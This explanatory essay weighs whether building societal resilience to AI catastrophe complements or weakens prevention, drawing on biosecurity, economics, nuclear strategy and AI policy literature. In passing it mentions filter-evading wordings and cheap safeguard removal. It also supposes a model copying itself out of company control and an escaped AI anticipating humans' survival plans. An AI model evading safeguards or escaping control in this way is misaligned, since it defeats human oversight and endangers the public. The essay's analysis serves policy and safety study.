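# Does building societal resilience to AI catastrophe help or hinder prevention?

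## What prevention and resilience mean, and how one could weaken the other

An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible. It might be a pandemic from a pathogen that people made with a chatbot's help, a wave of cyberattacks on power and water systems, or a loss of control, in which no one controls the AI systems and regaining control is extremely hard or impossible. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. It includes alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), safeguards inside AI models, limits on development, and controls on who gets dangerous capabilities. Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm that prevention did not stop.

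Governments, foundations and AI companies now pay for both prevention and resilience, and official documents usually present the two as complementary. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities, has a chapter on societal resilience alongside chapters on assessing, building and controlling AI systems. However, resilience might undermine prevention, because a country that feels ready for an engineered pandemic could be slower to regulate the AI models that might help someone start one.

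### One pandemic, step by step

Suppose that a person with a little laboratory training wants to cause a pandemic and asks an AI model for help. Language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), and controlled trials have found that the models significantly help people with modest scientific backgrounds.

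The first obstacle is the model's safeguards. Its developer may have removed dangerous virology from what the model knows, trained it to refuse requests for that information, or added filters that block them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains why these safeguards don't always prevent misuse. Some developers release models without them. Small teams that have a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Users find wordings that get around the filters, and thieves may steal the weights of a model its developer meant to keep private.

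An attacker who has instructions still needs materials, including synthetic DNA. A DNA supplier can screen the order by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new screening policy, which the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screener that the federal standards agency has verified, and must report any flagged orders. Benchtop machines that print DNA must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories,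 companies or individuals, so the attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

If the attack goes ahead, the remaining measures deal with the outbreak. Wastewater monitoring and routine genetic sequencing may detect the pathogen early. Contact tracing and quarantine slow its spread, and masks and cleaner indoor air reduce infections while laboratories develop tests, treatments and vaccines. Then hospitals, supply chains and public institutions have to recover, and governments change their rules before the next outbreak.

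### Where the border blurs

The two ends of this sequence are easy to label, since a model's refusal is prevention and a stockpile of masks is resilience. The measures in the middle are harder to label, especially DNA screening, which stops an attack before anyone falls ill but often appears on lists of resilience measures.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines resilience as the ability of a society's systems to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" the damage that general-purpose AI may cause. Resistance measures come before a shock and make it less likely or less severe. Absorption measures keep critical functions going during the shock, recovery measures restore normal function, and adaptation measures change the system so that it is less vulnerable next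 time. Since "resist" includes making a shock less likely, the definition covers some of what most people would call prevention.

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study of AI-assisted biological threats from Harvard's Belfer Center, draw the line elsewhere. They file DNA screening under prevention, together with guardrails on AI models, and keep resilience for the sustained ability to reduce harmful effects and recover quickly. (They also give the name "deterrence by resilience" to the entire sequence, prevention included, which does not help.)

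| Measure | What it does | Bengio and colleagues | Sherwood-Randall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Deny the attacker AI help | Technical safeguard, separate from resilience | Prevention |
| DNA synthesis screening | Denies the attacker materials | Resilience (resist) | Prevention |
| Early detection | Gives warning of an outbreak | Resilience (absorb) | Detection |
| Stockpiled vaccines and equipment | Reduce illness and death | Resilience (recover) | Response |
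| International biosecurity cooperation | Prepares for later threats | Resilience (adapt) | Resilience |

The disagreement is mostly about what should be prevented. A biosecurity specialist wants to prevent attacks, which screening does, while someone who works on AI policy often wants to prevent dangerous AI capabilities, which screening doesn't affect. Bernardi and colleagues spell out the second view. They describe harm as a chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Interventions on the first two steps modify capabilities, while "adaptation" is anything that reduces the damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare this to climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway. Under this scheme,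 screening is a kind of adaptation they call avoidance, because it keeps a key resource from the person who would misuse the AI.

Both ways of drawing the line are reasonable, but people who draw it differently can easily talk past one another. An argument that masks breed complacency may not apply to screening, for example, and evidence that screening works doesn't show that masks do. Some uses of "resilience" are even looser. The OpenAI Foundation counts the safety of AI models themselves as a branch of "AI resilience" (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Woollaston (2026) gathered the views of more than 50 experts in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and they did not entirely agree on a meaning.

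The word "resilience" also contains an older tension. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how well societies could handle AI risks, separates coping, which preserves an existing system, from adaptation, which may change it permanently. A hospital that restores its old computer systems after a cyberattack but leaves the same security flaw in place has coped without adapting.

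### What is known about resilience so far

Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Some measures are fairly mature, such as the procedures organizations follow after a cyberattack. Others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work in an AI context, and the examples in their survey come from earlier dangers unrelated to AI. A measure that works in one place may also fail in another with a different language or weaker institutions.

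A defense may depend on systems outside it. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. A stockpile of vaccines could fail in the same way if nobody can deliver it.

A resilience program can also add directly to the danger, even if no one becomes careless and no budget shrinks. Some defenses use AI, and a tool that finds holes in software for the people who patch them can find the same holes for an attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may widen it.

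### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two things substitutes if having one lowers the value of adding the other, as with tea and coffee for most people. They call them complements if having one raises the value of adding the other, as with a torch and its batteries.

Simple arithmetic makes prevention and resilience look like substitutes. The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its damage. If there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, the expected loss is 1 million lives, and an AI model safeguard that halves the probability saves 500,000 lives in expectation. If masks and fast vaccines had already cut the possible toll to 5 million, the same safeguard would save only 250,000. It would still be very valuable, but the case for it would be weaker.

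Prevention and resilience complement each other when defenses can be overwhelmed. If a country's laboratories and stockpiles can handle only one engineered outbreak at a time, they are of little use against ten at once. Safeguards that limit the number of attacks therefore make those defenses more useful.

Policy documents often say that resilience "complements" prevention, usually in the sense that it adds a layer of protection. The two can still be substitutes in the economist's sense, meaning that more of one reduces demand for the other. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a crucial complement to restrictions on AI, but they also argue that a well-adapted society could enjoy more of the benefits of openly released models, whose weights anyone can download, with less of the harm. More resilience could therefore justify looser restrictions, which they present as an advantage. It may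 be one, but people worried about prevention would fear that loosening.

If resilience cuts the damage from a catastrophe by a fraction *r*, it lowers the expected loss unless weaker prevention multiplies the probability by 1/(1 − *r*) or more. Defenses that halve the damage are worth having unless they at least double the chance of catastrophe. Defenses that cut the damage by a tenth stop being worth having once they raise a 10 percent chance to a little over 11 percent. A weak defense that makes people feel very safe is therefore dangerous, and it is hard to rule out because most AI resilience measures have been tested so little. If resilience cannot reduce the damage at all, *r* is zero and any weakening of prevention raises the expected loss.

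### Four ways resilience could weaken prevention

Resilience work could take money and staff from prevention. A biologist who is designing wastewater monitoring is not testing AI models for dangerous knowledge, and money a foundation grants for one can't go to the other. So far the sums for resilience are small beside those in the AI industry, though the more relevant comparison is with prevention budgets. Bengio and colleagues mention a UK government grant program worth up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. They also note a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, which covers a range of causes including AI resilience. Some spending helps both resilience and prevention. Planners preparing for AI incidents need records of them, and developers and regulators can use the same records to see where safeguards failed.

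Resilience could also make people less careful. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone or something else will bear part of the loss. An AI company that expects a quick vaccine might release a risky model sooner, and voters who trust the vaccine might not mind. Insurance is the textbook case, yet Bengio and colleagues list it among the measures that could encourage investment in safety. Insurance can encourage carelessness if every developer pays the same price, but charging reckless developers more gives them a reason to be careful. Exercises and public education could also reduce carelessness, because people who have rehearsed a disaster may find it harder to dismiss.

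Resilience could also weaken prevention by reducing the political pressure for it. Laws that restrict a profitable industry tend to need alarm behind them, and visible preparations may calm people down. A company can also point to its spending on resilience when legislators propose rules. But DNA screening, which is often called a resilience measure, suggests that resilience can increase the demand for binding rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how screening moved from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action in the United States, with the industry supporting codified requirements. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for a screening law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic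 Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organize the letter. However, these rules would bind the sellers of DNA. An AI executive can sign such a letter and still oppose limits on AI models, so it is weak evidence that resilience helps prevention at the source.

The fourth way comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means discouraging an opponent's act by making the opponent expect to lose more than it would gain. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, deterrence rested on the second strike, which is retaliation by nuclear forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. Neither side could gain by striking first if the other could still destroy its cities afterwards. Strategists came to think that civil defense, meaning measures such as shelters, evacuation and stockpiles that protect civilians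 in war, could be dangerous because it weakens this deterrence. If one side can protect most of its people, it has less to fear from a second strike and less reason to hold back. The exposed side, knowing this, may take the shelters for preparations to attack, and respond by building more missiles or, in a crisis, by firing early.

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports the opposite view, that civil defense strengthened deterrence because an enemy would more readily believe that a country able to protect its own people would retaliate. It also reports the fear that a vigorous program would make nuclear war seem "survivable" rather than "unthinkable" and so more likely. That fear is as much about moral hazard as about deterrence, and the Cold War debate often mixed the two.

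Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect resilience to deter AI-assisted attacks. They distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which keeps an adversary from obtaining a capability or achieving its aims. They argue that both are unreliable in biology, since it may be impossible to prove who released a pathogen, and the culprit may be a small group with no territory to retaliate against. A society that detects outbreaks and recovers from them quickly makes an attack less attractive, whoever is behind it. This argument holds only if the attacker weighs the odds of success, which not every terrorist does. Still, the Cold War objection hardly applies to terrorist groups, because they have no second-strike capability that a vaccine could undermine. The objection is harder to dismiss for rival states, whose restraint may depend partly on what each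 could do to the other.

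## The view that resilience is a second layer behind prevention

The usual case for pairing resilience with prevention is that prevention will sometimes fail, and a prepared society will suffer less when it does. Bengio and colleagues call this defense in depth, a safety engineering term for using several protections so that nobody depends too heavily on one.

Stated that way, the view is hard to dispute, but it becomes easier once someone explains why prevention would fail and whether the second layer would still work when it did.

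### Why restrictions get harder to maintain

Bernardi and colleagues start from the falling cost of building AI. In 2020, OpenAI needed an estimated $4.6 million or more worth of computing to train GPT-3, then its leading language model. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

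A rule that restricts every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore cover more developers each year, and perhaps one day individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think policing so many people would be impractical and undesirable. A rule that covers only the most capable models of the day is easier to maintain, since few companies can build them. But it stops covering older models as newer ones overtake them, and the older models are no less dangerous than before, so society needs some other protection by then. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) extends the argument to capability gains that come from outside the model, which controls on models can miss.

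On this account, restrictions are useful mainly because they give people time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company opens a new model to a few users first and widens access gradually while everyone else prepares. They also want defenders to use the most capable models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get equally good models. Prevention and resilience are complements in the economist's sense, because a delay is more valuable if people use it to prepare, and many preparations are impossible without a delay. This is a better argument for the two-layer view than the general point that two protections are better than one.

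How much a country can prepare during a delay depends on how long the delay lasts. A few months may be enough to patch a lot of software, but not to build vaccine factories or replace the old computers in hospitals.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, defense keeps the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

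Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to one person to trick them into giving access to a computer system. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write such emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, breaks in, and sells what he finds to a foreign government. That government copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

The manufacturer can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can threaten to punish the criminal. To defend itself, the company can train staff to spot suspicious emails, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval each time. As a remedy, the company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that the thief can't tell which designs are real. The government could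 also make it less tempting for the company's engineers to work for the buyer, who may be unable to use the documents without their know-how.

All of this work has to be repeated because criminals adjust. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe a three-step cycle: assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then adopt the best ones and measure whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going, which is more demanding than owning a stockpile.

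For spear phishing, the cycle might begin before a new model comes out, with testers checking how convincing its emails are and warning companies what to expect. After the release, incident reports would show whom criminals are targeting, and companies would compare their options. Training is cheap but people forget it, while requiring a colleague's approval slows everyone down. A trial with fake phishing emails can measure how much the training helps. Companies would then adopt whatever works best for the cost, count the break-ins, and start again when the emails change.

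*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay on the same framework, offers road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving. This is encouraging, but deaths had risen with traffic for decades before that.

The cycle suits car crashes and phishing emails unusually well because each incident is small and there are many of them, so a society can survive its failures and learn from them. But an engineered pandemic might do its worst damage the first time. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms could be irreversible, and that societies took decades to act on what they knew about smoking. For rare catastrophes, the first step has to rely on forecasts and tests, and the third step, measuring what works, is mostly guesswork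 until one happens.

### Multiplying the layers

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) also gives a mathematical version of the layered view, dividing protection into prevention, response and resilience. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible, for example through isolated communities with stored food. Most writers on AI policy use "resilience" more broadly.

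Extinction requires a threat to get through all three layers, so its probability is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. Suppose that these chances are 10, 20 and 50 percent. The probability of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 percent. Halving any one of the three lowers it to 0.5 percent, and it makes no difference which.

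Planners should therefore look for the chance they can halve most cheaply, rather than the one they can lower by the most percentage points. Cutting *c* from 10 to 5 percent halves the total from 1 percent to 0.5, while cutting *e* by the same five points, from 50 to 45 percent, only lowers the total to 0.9 percent. Some layers may not be worth the effort. A large asteroid impact will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and not on containing the impact.

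"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" concludes that a large budget should usually go to all three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience). The first money spent on a layer buys the cheapest improvements, and after that the same money does more good in another layer. A small budget may run out before that point, so it could be best to strengthen a single layer.

Prevention and resilience are substitutes in reducing the expected loss from an AI catastrophe, as they are for a pandemic, because each improvement leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Diminishing returns justify spreading money across both.

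The formula also counts only extinction, so a pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Someone who also cares about smaller catastrophes would shift money toward prevention and response, since shelters for a few thousand survivors would not prevent those deaths.

### When one cause defeats several layers

In 2011 the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan withstood a huge earthquake and then melted down because of the tsunami that followed. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, the wave bypassed several safety layers at once. It flooded the diesel generators that supplied emergency power and some of the batteries meant to take over if the generators failed.

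Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter whether safety techniques fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent. If they always fail under the same conditions, they will fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of them add nothing.

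The same thing happens in the three-layer example. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that something defeats all three layers at once, and that otherwise they fail 10, 20 and 50 percent of the time, as before.

| Improvement | Chance of extinction, independent layers | Chance of extinction, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.98% |
| Halve one layer's own failure rate | 0.5% | 2.49% |
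| Halve all three layers' own failure rates | 0.125% | 2.12% |
| Halve the common cause | Does not apply | 1.99% |

Halving one layer's failure rate now cuts the total by about a sixth. Halving all three rates cuts it less than halving the chance of the common cause. The formula still holds, because *g* and *e* are the chances of failure once the earlier layers have failed. In this example those chances are about 34 and 75 percent, but a planner who studied each layer under ordinary conditions would have estimated 20 and 50 percent.

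Dung and Mai's study is relevant to how likely one cause is to defeat both prevention and resilience in an AI catastrophe, but it covers only prevention. They compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems with seven general ways such techniques could fail, including a sudden jump in AI capability and developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses.

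That conclusion supports the case for resilience. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable protection can deserve priority if it fails under different conditions from the rest. A jump in AI capability might defeat several alignment techniques together, but it wouldn't make a stockpile of masks less effective. If the harm is a pandemic, the masks are a separate layer of protection, whereas an eighth alignment technique might fail along with the others.

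Resilience loses this advantage when the defenses run on AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote using 23 models, and also found substantial overlap in their failures. Other research suggests that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike. If related models screen DNA orders, patch software and monitor other AI systems, the same flaw could make all three defenses fail.

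An intelligent opponent could also cause both layers to fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an agent trying to kill everyone, such as a powerful AI trying to stop humans from interfering with its goals, could anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. Unlike a virus, an AI system might be able to read an emergency plan. The layers are therefore likely to be much more independent against an accident or a small terrorist group than against an AI that has escaped control.

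Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also acknowledge that they ignored interactions between the layers, such as the possibility that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research into a treatment. They do not discuss whether a stronger second layer could make people neglect the first, which is the interaction that most worries critics of resilience.

### Why companies underprepare

Little of this second layer exists. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines the policies in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out which AI capabilities would trigger stricter safeguards. These policies concentrate on prevention. They commit a company to test its models and to hold back any model that lacks the required safeguards, but they contain little on how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together after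 a failure.

Some failures would fall between the policies' categories. A cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, turning a computer problem into a disease problem. Or a model might copy itself out of a company's control but then fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was. Mengesha expects that in a crisis like this, the key people would be having the necessary conversations for the first time.

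Mengesha's explanation is economic. The benefits of preparedness spread across society, while the costs fall on the few companies that must slow down, limit a product or keep staff on standby, so each company would rather someone else paid. Companies also benefit from being vague, since a published plan limits what their managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. This is a familiar account of why public goods are scarce, and it fits the AI industry well. But it also applies to much of prevention, so it can't fully explain why companies write policies about prevention and not preparedness. Part of the reason may be that companies control their own models but not hospitals or power grids.

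The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. If two companies both expected a cloud provider to shut down a runaway model, and the provider had no plan to do so, they would all learn this before an emergency. Good plans could earn a company access to public computing or government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

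Parts of this have precedents. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks within set times, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying accidents. A basic registry would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans, so a government could try one cheaply.

Mengesha acknowledges that the proposal could go wrong. Companies might file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, industry might capture the panel, and everyone might mistake having plans for being ready. The scenarios could also be too mild. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. The flow substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis (Sakharov 2026,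 *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). A shared library could spread an error like that to every organization that planned from it.

Mengesha concedes that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and does not present any of this as an alternative to prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula suggests why prevention dominates. If a hostile AI would get past response and recovery nearly every time, *g* and *e* are close to 100 percent and hard to halve, so most of the achievable gain lies in prevention. Mengesha's claim is about where additional effort should go, because even prevention that works 99 percent of the time will eventually let something through. Both positions can be right, but the concession means that the case for a second layer is strongest for less severe catastrophes.

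### Measuring readiness

A government that wants a second layer needs a way to tell whether it has one. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes measuring coping and adaptation separately, along with vulnerability. Vulnerability is how exposed a society is to begin with, for example through its reliance on online services. The coping indicators include medicine stockpiles, and the adaptation indicators include DNA screening and the training of cybersecurity staff.

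Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. Australia got top marks for real-time disease surveillance. But it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it did not require companies to screen DNA orders. Only 15 percent of government bodies had the required cybersecurity practices in place in 2024.

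These facts are useful, but without a target or comparable results for other countries, Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was ready. They also did not calculate an overall score. Some of the evidence was thin. For example, one entry is a B-minus that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave to Australia's plan for chemical and biological emergencies. The trial also left out loss of control, because nobody had defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to handle it.

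As one use of the framework, Gandhi and colleagues propose that AI developers consider a country's readiness when they set safeguards. A model with some ability to carry out cyberattacks might be a lower priority in a country with strong cyber defenses, while weak defenses could justify stricter refusals. This openly substitutes resilience for some prevention, which may be sensible for harms that stay in one place. It makes much less sense for a pathogen, which could start in the least prepared country and spread to the rest, or for a model whose weights anyone can download.

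In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to examine what companies do for society's readiness. They focused on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, and drew up 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt its agents quickly and whether it discloses incidents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on each indicator.

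Microsoft did well on testing its agents' capabilities, giving each agent a verifiable identity and selling security tools. The documents had much less on limits the company would not cross, emergency shutdown, public reporting of incidents and help for people harmed by its agents. Simons and colleagues note that coverage was strongest where resilience matched the company's product strategy and weakest where a commitment would burden the company. Mengesha's account of costs and benefits roughly predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one company's published documents, which may omit existing measures. Nobody has yet checked whether companies that score well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents, a test that Simons and colleagues recommend.

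## The view that resilience should come first

Unlike people who treat resilience as a second layer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put it before prevention in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which had large effects but spread slowly and stayed under human control. They want governments to build AI policy around resilience and to reject nonproliferation, the part of prevention that restricts who can obtain dangerous AI models, chips or knowledge. They think nonproliferation weakens resilience, whereas the usual worry is that building resilience will weaken prevention.

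### Why restrictions might make things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the limits of what an AI model can know about its user. A criminal planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarize an employee's public posts, and then ask for a persuasive email. Each request is harmless alone, and the plan that connects them exists only in the criminal's own software. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so a developer who makes it refuse such requests will mostly frustrate honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses belong downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the purchase of materials. They still see some use in training models to refuse, because it deters casual wrongdoers.

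Phishing is a convenient example for people who hold this view. The purpose of a request for help making a virus more contagious is much clearer, and far fewer honest users would need the answer.

A different problem with restricting who gets the models is that people can get around the restrictions. Like Bernardi and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to become harder to enforce as training costs fall. They add that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, that states and large companies can afford the training anyway, and that criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Keeping the restrictions effective would require increasingly harsh powers.

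The restrictions would leave fewer companies in the market. Many applications would then run on the same few models, and one flaw would expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. A society that had relied on the restrictions would have little else to protect it if someone stole a model's weights.

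More competition might not cure the first of these problems, because capable models from different companies may still share the same errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use the word "nonproliferation" more broadly than most people would, to include deleting dangerous knowledge from a model and letting a model read a user's search history to judge their intentions. These measures all involve central control. They argue that such measures can give AI systems more data and autonomy, and so help to create the powerful AI that safety advocates fear. That is a fair objection to reading search histories, but a weak one to deleting knowledge of virology, which makes the model less capable.

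They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building expertise, through research funding and transparency rules for example;
- direct defenses, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and authority over it widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

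They acknowledge that the fourth group could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public, so a government that changed course would only affect later releases.

This grouping considerably narrows the conflict between prevention and resilience. Vaccines, DNA screening and software patches don't make a dangerous AI harder to control, but open models might. A person could therefore support the first three groups and reject the fourth.

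### When they would accept stronger measures

In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI's slow economic effects but thought its dangers could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the slow spread of AI through the economy offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before using a new model. The danger depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, which is called the offense-defense balance.

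They are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. The essay admits that the early internet was less secure, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. AI could upset the balance again, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended.

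Their case for biology is weaker because they don't show that defenders have the advantage there. They point out instead that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of those steps. In 2025 they had argued that bioterrorism was no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons was already online. The controlled trials in which AI models significantly helped people with modest scientific training count against that comparison.

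Narayanan and Kapoor now estimate that nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities by a few months at most. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open models, license new releases, and perhaps limit who can use models through the companies' own services.

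They don't rule out every restriction, but they think one is harder to justify if it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limits people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. Voluntary testing of models before release does fairly well on these criteria, and they accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

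That puts them close to Bernardi and colleagues, who also value restrictions for the extra time they provide. The remaining disagreement is about stricter measures and whether anyone would use that time.

On the second point, Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay is discouraging. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to help thousands of hospitals and utilities. They write that veto points and procedures have built up over decades and hobbled the US government. The government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as legal protection for safety researchers. Restricting AI companies is tempting by comparison, because the president can do much of it alone.

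Those who put resilience first answer that governments should repair ordinary policymaking. That would be worth doing even without AI, but a country can't rely on defenses its government can't build, and the repair would take much longer than a few months. They reply, in effect, that restriction is a worse bet, because one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it and the damage would be greater in a country that had not prepared. This shows that restrictions without preparation are dangerous. To show that prevention undermines resilience, they would also need evidence that governments which restrict AI prepare less. So far they have mainly argued that restriction draws attention away from preparation.

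### Wildavsky's conditions

The preference for recovery over prediction is much older than this debate. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for it in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The book contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. The chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* gives banning a drug as an example of anticipation, and a biomedical industry that can invent drugs for new diseases as an example of resilience.

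Anticipation works only if people know what will happen, when, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then do it. Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, that Wildavsky wanted society to lean toward resilience even when it could predict a danger but didn't know what to do about it, or knew what to do but couldn't predict the danger. Resilience needs much less foresight. According to an article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky in Econlib's encyclopedia, it needs a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communication and organizational capacity, that people can use on whatever problem arises.

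The two strategies compete for those resources. Far more disasters are possible than ever happen, so a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need to recover from those that do. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) adds that prevention tends to favor large organizations that all respond in the same way. Surprises may then be rarer, but each one is more likely to be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor make nearly the same argument when they warn about single points of failure.

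AI seems to suit Wildavsky's case well, since forecasters' estimates of its dangers often differ by orders of magnitude, but some of these dangers are less uncertain than others. Biologists know many of the pathogens that an attacker might try to make, and suppliers know how to screen DNA orders for them. Nobody knows when an attack will come, but this danger comes much closer to meeting the conditions for anticipation than, say, AI's effect on elections does.

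Wildavsky also set limits on his case for resilience. In the 1979 letter he described the choice as one of balance, and said that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's capacity to respond. He would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that in a world where the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

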